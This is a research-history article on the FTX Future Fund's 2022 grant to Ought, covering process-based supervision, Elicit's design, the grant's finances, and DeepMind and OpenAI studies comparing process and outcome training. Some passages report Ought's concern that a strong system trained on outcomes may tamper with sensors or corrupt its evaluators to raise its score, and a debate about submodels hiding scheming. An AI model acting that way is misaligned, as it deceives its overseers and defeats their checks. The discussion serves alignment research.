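# The FTX Future Fund's 2022 grant to Ought for Elicit and process-based supervision

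## Ought and its case for supervising process, up to April 2022

Process-based supervision trains or judges an AI system on its individual reasoning steps, each of which a person can understand. Outcome-based supervision uses only the final result. Ought, a small nonprofit research lab, argued for process-based supervision. It built Elicit, a research assistant that runs on language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it), partly to find out whether the approach could work. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the FTX Foundation's grantmaking arm for long-term causes, gave Ought $5 million.

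Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* (2018), the write-up of an early grant, names only one founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab. Posting later as stuhlmueller, he called himself and Jungwon Byun cofounders. Ought first studied factored cognition, which Stuhlmüller defined as the research question of whether and how complex thinking can be broken into small pieces that each make sense alone. The question mattered for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because the researcher Paul Christiano had proposed a training scheme in which many people would each do one small piece of a hard problem and a model would then learn from their combined answers. Ought tried breaking up problems this way in small experiments with people who knew the research background, and changed the set-up from week to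 week. It also built Ergo, a programming library for forecasting, and concluded, as stuhlmueller later explained, that good forecasts depended less on software than on the research behind them. That led to Elicit. By April 2022 about 1,500 people used Elicit each month, by Ought's count, and Stuhlmüller regarded it as a continuation of the earlier experiments, with language models now doing the small pieces.

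Ought's money came from a small group of donors with long-term concerns. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists three grants totaling about $3.1 million: $525,000 in 2018, $1 million in 2019 and $1,593,333 in 2020. Ought (2020) reported a further $900,000 from Christiano. Through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes grant rounds for a few philanthropists, Ought received $250,000 in late 2019 and $542,000 in 2021, most of it from Jaan Tallinn. EA Funds, which pools donations from supporters of effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good), added $10,000 in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) round and $50,000 in its *April 2019* (2019) round. That fund's managers wanted Ought to broaden its donor base, since almost all its money then came from two sources. The donors were also not fully independent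 of one another. Christiano advised Open Philanthropy, which cited its trust in his judgment as a reason for its first grant, and he was the main source of the ideas that Ought was testing.

### The spectrum

In April 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay explaining why Ought built systems the way it did. They presented almost none of the ideas as new and gave most of the credit to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind.

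Ought placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At the outcome-based end, designers train the whole system "end to end", adjusting every internal part based on one measure of the final result. At the process-based end, designers divide the task into steps that a person can understand, then supervise each step directly.

DeepMind's MuZero was Ought's example of the outcome-based end. MuZero reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human games to learn from and without the rules built in. It consists of three neural networks:

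- a representation network, which turns observations into an internal state;
- a dynamics network, which takes a state and an action and gives the next state;
- a prediction network, which takes a state and gives its value and a spread of probabilities over the next actions.

Training adjusts all three networks together, for expected reward and for consistency with one another, even though they appear to have separate jobs and the dynamics network looks like a model of the game. This procedure doesn't require the internal states to match anything a player would recognize. The three functions only need to predict, when chained together, the actions that bring reward.

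People also trust many things because they understand the process behind them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and its modules. Archaeologists estimate the age of the first stone tools from the sediment around them, and date the sediment from iron-bearing minerals that preserve the state of the earth's magnetic field at the time. Nobody can check the date against the event itself, so confidence in it has to come from each step of the reasoning.

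Most real systems would fall somewhere in between, and Ought gave the example of WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions by searching the web. A fully outcome-based version would map questions directly to answers. A fully process-based version would use separate models to write search queries, extract relevant passages and shorten long answers, and each model would learn from human demonstrations or feedback for its task. WebGPT keeps the separate steps but learns how to search from ratings of the final answer, so a query counts as good if well-rated answers tend to follow it, whether or not the query makes sense to a person.

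Perhaps the clearest case Ought imagined is an adviser for business decisions. An outcome-based adviser learns from business returns which actions looked good in hindsight, while a process-based one learns which actions look good in foresight from a human supervisor who has AI tools for thinking the decision through.

The process-based end of the spectrum is an ideal. Neural networks always involve some outcome-based training, because the numbers within each layer are set to whatever makes the whole network perform well.

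### Iron supplements, step by step

Ought's own working example was the review of scientific literature. Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements will help or harm them. Ought's procedure ran as follows:

1. Clarify the question. What kind of iron and what kind of supplement, in the hope of what benefit? What would settle the decision?
2. Search for candidate papers, using the question and related terms.
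3. Ask of each study whether it addresses this question or a close one, in a population similar to the reader; whether it is a randomized controlled trial or a meta-analysis of such trials; and whether its risk of bias is acceptably low, with no glaring criticisms outstanding.
4. Discard every study that fails any of these tests.
5. If studies remain, combine them into a summary that explains the evidence.
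6. If none remain, relax the question and return to step 2.

A person can check most of this without knowing whether iron helps. For example, they can read the paper's methods section to see whether a trial assigned its participants at random. To supervise outcomes instead, a designer would need to know how users fared after taking the advice and how they would have fared without it, and no single user can report both.

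Ought admitted that the procedure was "far from a great process". Screening divides easily into questions with short answers, but much of the judgment is in step 5, where someone has to weigh trials that disagree, and the procedure does not break that step into smaller ones.

To turn such a procedure into a trained system, designers collect human demonstrations and feedback for each subtask. Ought thinks the hard part is breaking a long task into short ones that are each meaningful on their own. Designers can do this by hand at first, and the system can do it later, because deciding how to split a task is itself a subtask. A reader asked whether the method could handle causal questions, such as how caffeine affects lifespan when no study has tested this directly. Stuhlmüller sketched a way to break down such questions. To find how X affects Y, one would look for an intermediate Z through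 which the effect passes, ask separately how X affects Z and how Z affects Y, and combine the answers. He warned that confounders, hidden factors that influence both the supposed cause and its effect, could still ruin the result.

Ought also wanted each step to run without access to the larger context. In another comment, stuhlmueller compared this with a related proposal, in which a model writes out its reasoning at length and people inspect the text. Written reasoning can leave out what actually produced the answer. If a step receives only its own small input, it can affect the conclusion only through the recorded question and reply, so the record is more likely to be complete and to be the real cause of the conclusion.

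### Two reasons to prefer process

Ought's first reason for supervising process was usefulness. Some of the tasks people most need help with have consequences that arrive years later or that nobody can measure, such as forecasting the long-term effects of vaccines, choosing policies, planning, and AI alignment research. Ought wrote that outcome data for these tasks are "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather. Such data are easy to gather for tasks like holding someone's attention on a video, persuading someone in a short conversation, or predicting the next thirty minutes. If developers can train AI only on outcomes, it will improve faster at the second kind of task than at the first. Supervising the steps would let AI help where no final score exists, provided that the long task can be broken into short ones.

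Ought's second reason for supervising process was safety. Designers cannot write down everything they want from a powerful system, so they train it on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a good result. Proxies do not fully separate results that are good from results that only seem good. A weak system gains little from this flaw, but for a strong one, the easiest way to get a high score may be to tamper with the sensors that report the result or corrupt the institutions that judge it. Ought expected that systems would eventually do this if it were the easiest route. Process supervision, by contrast, does not train a system to maximize a score for its final result.

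Ought called this "safety by construction", but claimed only that people *may* be able to avoid the failure if they understand the role of every component and have good grounds to think that each one fills its role. The approach would also reduce what researchers have to discover by looking inside a trained network, because less of the computation would be hidden. Ought regarded it as a complement to such interpretability work.

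The argument has a gap because a person or a model still has to score each step, and a step can look sound without being sound. In a question session in August 2022, forum member Yonatan Cale made the related point that the submodels might themselves be misaligned. stuhlmueller answered that smaller models make hidden scheming less likely, and that narrower tasks make it easier to gather plenty of relevant feedback and to probe for specific faults. Those are differences of degree, and Ought claimed no more than that. It did not expect to eliminate end-to-end training, but thought that reducing it would help at the margin.

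The steps were also far from reliable at the time. When a reader asked about models misstating their sources, Stuhlmüller said this happened about 10 percent of the time after training on examples to imitate, which he called "obviously still unacceptable". If each step in a chain of five failed independently at that rate, only about 59 percent of chains would be free of error. Supervising the steps makes such errors easier to find, but they still have to be found. Stuhlmüller's proposed remedies included using models to verify other models' claims and searching for ways a claim could be wrong.

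Ought argued that the two reasons merge in the long run. If designers know how to train AI only on outcomes, either they cannot use it for most of the tasks people care about, or they use it anyway and get effective systems that pursue flawed goals.

### Two attractors

This matters more because Ought thought developers could not switch methods whenever they liked. It described both ends of the spectrum as attractors, because an architecture is hard to move away from once it is entrenched.

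A team that starts with a sensible division of a task has an incentive to supervise outcomes, because training the parts jointly on an overall measure of quality will almost always raise that measure. The parts then drift from their original jobs, and soon nobody can interpret them in isolation.

Ought gave a more elaborate account of the opposite pull, toward process. In an advanced process-based system, one component proposes actions and gives reasons for them. It might propose changing some of the system's own weights to improve results, even though this would make the system harder for people to understand. Another component reviews the proposal and rejects it, because every part is supposed to have a role that makes sense without reference to the global objective. This keeps the system process-based. Ought conceded that this pull was much narrower than the pull toward outcomes. It works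 only within individual systems, and it assumes a fairly sharp distinction between components that have a clear role and those that do not.

A commenter under the essay asked why the people who run such a system would add that rule when they face strong pressure to optimize the final measure. The commenter suggested economics as a likelier protection. The maker of a robot arm could train one network to turn camera images into motor commands, or could join a general vision network to a general action network, and the second option may be cheaper because many products can share the cost of training the parts. Another commenter noted that operators have a selfish reason to care about process, since a system tuned only to outcomes may misbehave in conditions unlike those of its training. Both protections seem more reliable than the one Ought proposed, because neither requires anyone to value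 legibility for its own sake.

The history of machine learning was the larger difficulty for Ought's case. Ought said that process-based systems were ahead in 2022, but this was a generous count because most systems in the world used little machine learning, and only for small, separate jobs such as ranking search results. Within machine learning, Ought acknowledged "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, which end-to-end training later replaced. By 2022 the structured systems were much worse, and nobody knew how to make them competitive on standard benchmarks. DeepMind and OpenAI also had better infrastructure for training on outcomes, and their research tastes favored it even where it worked less well.

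Ought therefore concluded that developing process-based systems was urgent. It thought that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would probably see the appeal of supervising process and might switch for the highest-stakes uses, but only if process-based systems were already good enough to be a realistic option. Ought also thought the world would likely be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based by the time AI transformed the economy, even if small amounts of outcome-based training remained.

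### Does hard thinking come apart?

In a mid-2022 post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth attacked the premise behind both of Ought's reasons, that long tasks can be broken into short ones. He labeled the post an uncharitable rant and warned that it conveyed his intuitions rather than his considered view.

His main evidence came from ordinary working life. Companies have every incentive to divide up hard thinking, but in his experience they do it badly, even when the staff are honest and willing, because coordination is scarce. In his example, a business owner who knows what a deal should achieve and a lawyer who knows the law will usually write a worse contract together than an owner who also knows the law. Nobody has found a general remedy for this problem, despite centuries of demand.

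Wentworth could also cite one of Ought's own experiments, in which participants worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Each had roughly five minutes and left notes in a shared document for the next person. One participant told Wentworth that people spent their time catching up and repeated one another's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone. Wentworth granted that some work divides well, such as work on assembly lines. But a strategy for aligning AI by decomposition needs nearly every subproblem to divide, and a single one that does not could make the strategy fail.

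The relay is weaker evidence than it first appears. Each participant had only five minutes, and the work passed from one person to the next, with no coordinator to send out questions and collect the answers. One researcher who disagreed with Wentworth had predicted the poor result in advance, and would have been considerably more hopeful if each participant had been given thirty minutes. He also argued that an organization made of copies of one model differs from a company, because the copies have less office politics and designers can work out an elaborate protocol once and reuse it everywhere with no extra work.

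Even so, the objection concerns a central part of Ought's design. Keeping the larger context out of each step makes the reasoning inspectable, but lack of context also undermined the relay. Literature review suffers less from this than most tasks because medical researchers have long had explicit protocols for it. Iron supplements are therefore an easy test, and success with them would be poor evidence about research whose steps nobody yet knows.

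Stuhlmüller's direct reply dealt mostly with method. He wrote that one-sided rants leave other people to fix the errors and assemble a balanced picture, and that working out one's considered view first would be more cooperative. Wentworth endorsed the criticism but thought the format was worthwhile despite its drawbacks. Stuhlmüller addressed the substance in other comments, where he wrote that decomposition might prove the safer method for powerful systems, provided that it keeps pace with end-to-end training as models grow. He described Elicit as Ought's attempt to find out. He had also admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in his earlier presentation of factored cognition. His examples split up concrete problems, such as rough numerical estimates, but for problems far beyond the human overseer, people would in effect have to specify general methods of learning and reasoning, which seemed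 harder to get right. This nearly concedes Wentworth's point about difficulty but leaves open whether it can be done.

### Would a better assistant speed up AI?

Another worry was that Elicit could do harm by succeeding. A reader commenting on Ought's April 2022 summary on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, asked whether the tool would strengthen companies, militaries and governments that care less about side effects. The exchange also covered the concern that Elicit would accelerate AI capabilities in general.

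Ought accepted that Elicit would contribute somewhat to AI capabilities. It expected this to be outweighed by more and better thinking about catastrophic risks and by a shift in machine learning toward methods that are easier to align. It also argued that Elicit could greatly speed up AI research only if it were extremely useful, in which case it should be extremely useful for safety research too.

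The argument from proportion is not enough, because benefit and harm could grow together with harm still the larger of the two. Which is larger depends on who uses Elicit and for what. If most of the researchers who adopt it are building more capable systems, improving it makes the balance worse. Ought seems to have seen this, since it promised to improve the balance by concentrating on safety research, especially conceptual work. "We're not doing this very well today," it admitted. It also promised to study how people used Elicit and to change its plans if the harms outweighed the benefits. The reader remained uneasy, and pointed out that powerful institutions rarely act on serious risks, such as pandemics, even when they can foresee them.

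Cale took up the same theme in the August session. A chess program did not much worry him, but an assistant for high-quality reasoning is general by design, and someone could use it to plan military robots within its normal purpose. stuhlmueller replied that purpose-built tools would serve such users better, and that Ought could monitor and restrict use. He considered misuse more tractable than alignment because it resembles problems people already deal with. For a system with general human-level ability, he saw little difference between advising and acting, so the long-run case for safety had to rest on how the system was built rather than on the defense that Elicit only gives advice.

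## The $5 million regrant of 2022

Ought's largest grant yet came from a donor only a few months old. At its launch in February 2022, the FTX Future Fund (2022) said it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle give up to $1 billion. The FTX Foundation's money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, with major contributions from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. Nick Beckstead ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Their areas of interest included the safe development of AI, biological risks, economic growth and effective altruism. They wanted to spend the first year testing ways to give money on a large scale, and most of the methods they tried first let people outside the fund find the projects.

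Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) made the grant to Ought public in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. They listed $5 million for Ought's work building Elicit and gave a one-sentence reason, that the work contributed to research on reducing alignment risk through "scaling human supervision via process-based systems". This summarizes Ought's own argument. The entry names the product first and the research aim second, whereas Open Philanthropy had given its earlier grants as general support. It sets no period or milestones, while some neighboring entries are more specific, such as $1 million for the Federation of American Scientists to employ two people on immigration and AI policy for three years.

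The fund did not give a date for its decision, but the possible range is fairly narrow. The first regrantors began work in late February, the update's totals run to mid-June, and the update appeared on the EA Forum on the night of June 30, US time. *ftx grants*, a copy of the fund's public lists in an online code repository, lists July 27, 2022 beside Ought's name, but it lists the same date beside dozens of unrelated grants, so this is probably when someone copied the list.

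### How a regrant worked

The fund set out its rules for regranting in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022). It gave an outside person, the regrantor, a budget to use within about six months. The regrantor found projects, dealt with the people running them and sent recommendations to the fund. Staff screened each recommendation, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and consistency with the fund's charitable mission and tax-exempt status. If they approved it, the fund arranged payment to the recipient.

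Regrantors were not employees and could not speak for the fund. They were paid according to the volume and quality of their grantmaking, and partly according to whether the fund later supported projects they had been first to back. A large recommendation presumably counted for more than a small one, although the fund published no formula.

About 20 people took part in the pilot. In early April the fund expanded the program to more than 100 regrantors and set aside more than $100 million for them. Their budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with more near the bottom of that range than the top. At least 50 other people, called grant recommenders, had no budget but could recommend grants through a short form, and the fund gave their recommendations some deference. The fund had partly randomized who joined which group to compare the two.

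The fund designed its approval process to be quick. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they would "presumptively approve" recommendations that passed the screening, and they usually answered within 72 hours. To show why speed mattered, they gave the example of Braden Leach, a law student with a pending offer from a law firm. A regrantor had read his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended a grant so that he could work on biosecurity policy instead. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for him to turn the firm down.

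Unlike Leach, Ought had no obvious need for a decision within three days, because it had been operating for years and had money in the bank. It is not known whether the fund took longer over this grant than over a typical one. It did take longer over some large requests in its open call for applications, where staff judged the proposals themselves.

The regranting method also affects how much the grant reveals about the fund's view of process-based supervision. Under the program's rules, the regrantor was mostly responsible for judging whether a project was worth funding, and staff looked mainly for reasons to refuse. In 2020, by contrast, Open Philanthropy set the size of its grant to Ought by combining a committee's judgments, and referred readers to earlier write-ups of the pros and cons. The Future Fund published no such assessment of Ought. Its one-sentence rationale shows that staff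 understood what Ought was trying to do, but is weak evidence that they had examined whether it would work.

### An unusual regrant

By mid-June the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments through three channels. It rounded the amounts, so the columns below do not add up exactly.

| Channel | Grants and investments | Total | AI grants and investments | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
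| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

Ought's $5 million was about 16 percent of all the money regranted and about 4 percent of everything the fund had given. It was 2.5 times the total of the 110 smallest regrants, which were each under $50,000 and came to about $2 million. If the fund counted the grant under AI, as the stated purpose suggests, it made up nearly half of the money in the fund's AI regrants and a quarter of its AI funding from all channels. The fund kept giving after June, and Fortune (2022) put its total awards at $160 million by September 1.

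Ought's regrant was the largest on the fund's list. The next largest was $2 million for the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, followed by $1 million each for the Federation of American Scientists and Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company. The fund had made 11 regrants of $500,000 or more, worth about $23 million in total, but its update lists only five of them, worth $9.5 million. The other six averaged a little over $2 million, so one of them could have been larger than Ought's.

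The grant was large for a program whose regrantors usually had budgets of "a few million dollars." That phrase has no exact ceiling, but $5 million is at or above the top of what it normally means, so a regrantor with such a budget would have had to spend all of it on Ought. The regrantor may have had more to spend, since the fund refilled the budgets of some very active regrantors who had used theirs up, and it could unlock more money for people whose choices it liked. Several regrantors might also have combined their budgets, or staff might have agreed to exceed one person's limit. The update does not explain which of these happened. The grant is closer in size to those that staff chose themselves, which averaged about $2.9 million, than to the average regrant of about $185,000.

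Ought was also not the sort of recipient the program was meant for. The FTX Future Fund had warned regrantors that it was less likely to approve money for organizations that effective altruist funders already routinely supported, because it mainly wanted to fund new things. Ought already had several such funders. Beckstead had previously worked on grants at one of them, Open Philanthropy, so the fund very likely knew about Ought without a regrantor's help. The fund did allow exceptions, and it may have made one because Elicit was fairly new.

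The fund estimated that about 80 percent of the regranted money went to grants it would probably have been happy to make without a regrantor's recommendation. The remaining 20 percent comes to about $6 million, which is just large enough to include Ought's $5 million, so the estimate doesn't settle whether the fund would have made this grant anyway. Ought's history with similar donors makes it more likely that the grant was among the 80 percent.

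### The unnamed recommender

The name of whoever recommended Ought is not public. When a reader asked in February whether the fund would announce its regrantors, the fund said it did not plan to publish the list for the time being. The entries for individual regrants do not name them either.

Readers discussed the reasons for keeping regrantors' names secret in the comments on the June update. Jeff Kaufman guessed that people seeking money would overwhelm any regrantor whose name was known. Ryan Carey thought a public list would make the system easy to game, since an applicant whom most regrantors had rejected could keep asking until one approved a harmful project. Another commenter, Gavin, worried that publicity would hurt regrantors' social lives, because every new acquaintance might be after a grant. He conceded that secrecy risked nepotism and weak accountability, but thought those risks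 were smaller.

These are sensible reasons for hiding names from applicants while a program is running, but they are weaker for a $5 million grant that the fund had already announced. Ought's supporters formed a small circle, and Christiano sat on its board without pay, in addition to his other ties to Ought and its donors. A knowledgeable recommender would quite likely have known the people involved. The fund screened for conflicts of interest, and nothing suggests that it found or missed one here, but outsiders could not check because they did not know who the recommender was.

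### What reached Ought

Ought's Form 990, the annual return that most US nonprofits file with the tax authorities, is better evidence of whether Ought received the money than the grant's announcement. Ought's financial year ends in February, so the return for March 2022 to February 2023 covers the announcement, FTX's bankruptcy in November and the three months that followed. ProPublica's *Ought Inc* lists the figures for each year.

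| Year ending in February | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $809,500 | $546,024 | $292,751 |
| 2020 | $4,745,714 | $1,183,867 | $3,835,849 |
| 2021 | $1,775,188 | $1,174,218 | $4,425,979 |
| 2022 | $766,287 | $1,559,266 | $3,767,971 |
| 2023 | $5,002,325 | $3,124,620 | $5,706,738 |

Ought received $5,002,325 in contributions in the year of the grant. If the Future Fund paid the full $5 million, all other donors together gave $2,325. That seems low for an organization that had raised more than $750,000 the year before, but a group that has just received several years' worth of money has little reason to raise more. It is much less likely that the Future Fund paid only part of its grant and other donors happened to make up almost exactly the difference.

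By the end of February 2023, Ought had collected all the money it had counted as contributions. The figure could have included unpaid pledges because Ought used accrual accounting, under which a nonprofit generally records a firm pledge as income when the donor makes it and lists the unpaid part as an asset, a grant receivable, until the money arrives. But Siviq's *Ought Inc*, which reproduces the return line by line, shows no receivable on the balance sheet at that date. Of the $5.92 million in total assets, $5.89 million was in cash, savings and temporary cash investments.

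The same balance sheet lists all of Ought's net assets as "without donor restrictions". This is consistent with a grant that Ought could spend freely, but it does not prove that the grant agreement had no conditions. Accountants treat a gift as restricted only if the donor limits it to something narrower than the organization's general work. In the return, Ought described its current activity as building Elicit, so a grant for building Elicit would hardly have limited Ought. The agreement might also have required reports or set other terms that do not appear on a balance sheet.

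The public copy of Ought's tax return is consistent with the grant having been paid in full and without restriction, but it does not identify the Future Fund as the payer. Nonprofits must list their large donors for the tax authorities, but they can usually keep the names out of the public copy. In Ought's return, the word "RESTRICTED" replaces every donor's name, address and amount. The word refers to access to the information, not to restrictions on the money.

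### How much difference $5 million made

The $5 million grant exceeded the $4.75 million Ought had raised in its best earlier year and equaled about three-fifths of its reported contributions over the previous five years. At the previous year's spending rate of $1.56 million, it would have lasted more than three years.

However, Ought did not immediately need the money. It had started the year with $3.77 million in net assets, enough for about two years and five months at the same rate, although it had spent about twice as much as it took in over the previous year. The grant gave it the chance to grow.

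Ought's spending doubled to $3.12 million in the year of the grant. Pay and benefits rose from $1.01 million to $1.74 million, for a staff of about ten. Information technology cost another $1.13 million, more than a third of the total. The return does not break this amount down, but computing and access to language models probably accounted for much of it, because Ought's product sent users' questions through such models. Users paid for almost none of Ought's spending, as its income from services was only $4,000.

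Even after that increase, Ought ended February 2023 with $5.71 million, about $1.9 million more than it had at the start of the year. Without the $5 million, and with everything else the same, it would have had about $700,000 left, less than three months of spending at the new rate. Ought therefore could not have kept up its new level of spending for long on its old reserves. These figures don't show that it would have closed without the grant, since it would surely have grown more slowly or raised money elsewhere.

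Ought's three voting directors, Stuhlmüller, Christiano and Owain Evans, controlled the money. According to the return, Stuhlmüller was also the organization's "sole member", which gave him the exclusive right to elect directors and to vote on any sale of substantially all of its assets.

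## What Ought built, and how process supervision has fared since

Ought's accounts show no donor restrictions on its money, so nobody can trace any particular work to the Future Fund's grant. While it held the grant, Ought kept extending Elicit, released software for building similar systems, and published a paper on making them more accurate.

### How Elicit reviewed the literature

Ought (2022) described how a literature review ran in late April 2022, about two months before the grant became public:

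1. The user typed a question. Elicit dropped words such as "the" and "and" and kept the rest as keywords.
2. Elicit retrieved the titles and abstracts of the top 1,000 matches from Semantic Scholar, a free index of academic papers.
3. A small version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, ranked the papers by relevance. A second model refined the order, and Elicit kept the top eight.
4. For each of the eight, a larger GPT-3 model wrote what the abstract implied about the question. Ought had trained it on about 2,000 examples of questions, abstracts and takeaways.
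5. Other models filled in a table with details such as the number of participants, the treatment and the dose, and marked which studies were randomized controlled trials.
6. If the user opened a paper's details, Elicit also looked for later papers likely to criticize its methods.

Users could star useful papers, and Elicit would then follow citations in both directions to find more.

At that point Elicit read only abstracts. By January 2023 it could use a paper's full text to answer about 20 preset questions and any question the user wrote. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) explained in *Iterated Decomposition* that one model ranked the paper's paragraphs by relevance to the question, and a GPT-3 model then answered from the best paragraph or replied that the excerpt did not mention the answer. An undated guide from the State University of New York also lists a summary of evidence across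 the top papers as a feature.

In an essay for the OECD, Byun and Stuhlmüller described this design as training models for separate subtasks and then stringing them together. Most of the design fits Ought's definition of process supervision. The model that wrote takeaways learned from examples of takeaways, and Ought described no training on whether users reached the right conclusion. A user who doubted a table entry could click on it and compare it with the abstract. The ranking was harder to inspect because relevance scores came without reasons, so a user could not see why a paper had missed the top eight.

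Elicit left the hardest judgments to its users. It summarized bad studies the same way as good ones and offered only rough signs of quality, such as citation counts, the journal and the sample size. Of the steps in Ought's iron-supplement procedure, it did the searching and some of the screening, but users still had to assess the risk of bias and weigh trials with conflicting results. Ought told users to think of Elicit's output as 80 to 90 percent accurate.

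### Tools for taking questions apart

On September 28, 2022, Ought announced the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) and the Factored Cognition Primer in *A Library and Tutorial for Factored Cognition with Language Models*. ICE records the calls a program makes to a language model, including the input and output text, and displays them as a tree in a web browser. If the final answer is wrong, a developer can look through the tree for the call that caused it. The same program can run with answers from a model, a person, or a person who has first seen the model's answer.

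*Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022) taught the method through short programs. When one of them passed the question "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?" directly to the model, the answer was that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other dementias.

The program then split the question by asking the model for two to five subquestions that would make sense on their own. The model produced five: what creatine is, what cognition is, how creatine affects cognition, what its benefits for cognition are, and what its side effects on cognition are. Five more calls answered these separately. A seventh call repeated the original question with the five answers as background, and the model now replied that the evidence was mixed, with some studies finding better memory and reaction time and others finding no significant effect.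 Adding another layer of subquestions, which could take up to 37 calls, changed the answer to "inconclusive".

The later answers are more cautious, but every call relied on the model's training, and none looked up a study. One partial answer was that creatine improves cognition in healthy adults, and another was that the evidence was mixed. The tree shows this conflict but doesn't resolve it. Models of the time were also poor at checking answers. When Stuhlmüller and colleagues gave one the correct answer to a word problem about sharing cookies, it assigned a 7 percent chance to the answer being right. Adding the correct working raised this only to 32 percent.

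### Iterated decomposition

In January 2023 Reppert and colleagues, all at Ought, reported on using ICE to improve Elicit. A developer starts with a crude program and a set of questions with known answers. The developer runs the program on the questions, finds the model call that caused each error, and fixes that call by splitting it further, giving it more context or rewording its instructions. The developer repeats this until the program is accurate enough or the time and money run out.

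They applied the method to three kinds of task. The first was to determine whether a trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The second was to list a paper's experiments and the groups in each, and report how well participants kept to their treatment. The third was to answer questions about papers on language processing. All the scores below come from test questions that the developers had held back.

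| Task | Answers tested | Elicit's existing method | Improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there was a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What the placebo was | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Experiments in the paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Groups in each experiment | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Adherence to treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions on language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The existing method failed mostly because it missed the relevant passages. It misjudged 14 trials in the placebo task, and in every case it had missed the passage that stated most clearly that there was a placebo. The improved program ran the question on each paragraph separately and combined the answers. It also followed the steps a careful reader would take, identifying the groups in the trial, describing each one and checking whether participants could tell which group they were in. ICE showed that almost all the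 improvement came from combining the answers across paragraphs. Whenever the step-by-step analysis identified a likely placebo group, it also found that participants might be able to tell which group they were in, and its result was inconclusive.

A simple rule that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94 percent at detecting placebos, close to the elaborate program's 98 percent. The rule scored only 10 percent at describing them, so the decomposition helped more on the harder task, although 20 trials is a small sample.

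For adherence, the developers scored each paragraph by how unlikely the model was to reply that it did not mention the answer. This picked out 76 percent of the relevant paragraphs, up from 9 percent. They then included examples of experts' answers in the instructions, which raised accuracy from 61 to 70 percent. But a step that reviewed the selected paragraphs and discarded some lowered accuracy from 61 to 54 percent. Papers gave no adherence figures for 79 of the 135 groups, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored about 59 percent, more than Elicit's existing method.

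The same approach carried over to the language-processing papers with new examples and no redesign, which is the paper's best evidence that it generalizes. But the experiment could not test Ought's larger argument. The developers always had the correct answers and used them to decide which changes to keep, so outcomes guided the design even though each step stayed readable. Reppert and colleagues did not try the case where supervision matters most, when nobody knows the answer. They also did not train a rival system on outcomes or look for deceptive behavior. They expected that, without better tools, "outcome-based training will eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

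### Two comparisons on mathematics

Other laboratories did compare the two kinds of training directly. At DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Their paper, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, cites Ought's essay as a source of the distinction. The outcome-based models learned from their own solutions that reached the right number, while the process-based models learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. Some versions also used a second model, called a reward model, to score 96 attempts and choose among them.

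People then checked the reasoning in solutions with correct answers. "Reasoning error" below is the share of those solutions with at least one wrong step.

| Training | Method of choosing an answer | Wrong answers | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
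| Worked solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two approaches produced similar numbers of right answers, and the outcome-based one needed far less human writing, a few characters per problem instead of a full solution. Process-based training produced sounder reasoning, but how much sounder is uncertain because raters often disagreed. For final-answer training with a majority vote, the reasoning error rate was 7.9 percent if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7 percent if only one did.

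However, the reward model trained only on final answers agreed with people's labels for individual steps 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the labels it was trained on. Training a model to score well with this reward model, with no human-written steps beyond five examples, cut reasoning error to 5.5 percent. Uesato and colleagues warned that mathematics may be a special case, because wrong steps there rarely lead to right answers. Where manipulation can raise a score, a bad process can more easily produce a good outcome.

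In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. People labeled some 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution. The highest-scoring solution was correct for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems from the MATH dataset. On recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the solution it chose was correct for 72.9 percent of problems, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for a majority vote.

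Those two reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, with the large step-trained model supplying the labels. The models trained on step labels performed better than the others at every quantity of data. The team called this a negative "alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also improved performance. They cited Ought's essay for the claim that the method was safer.

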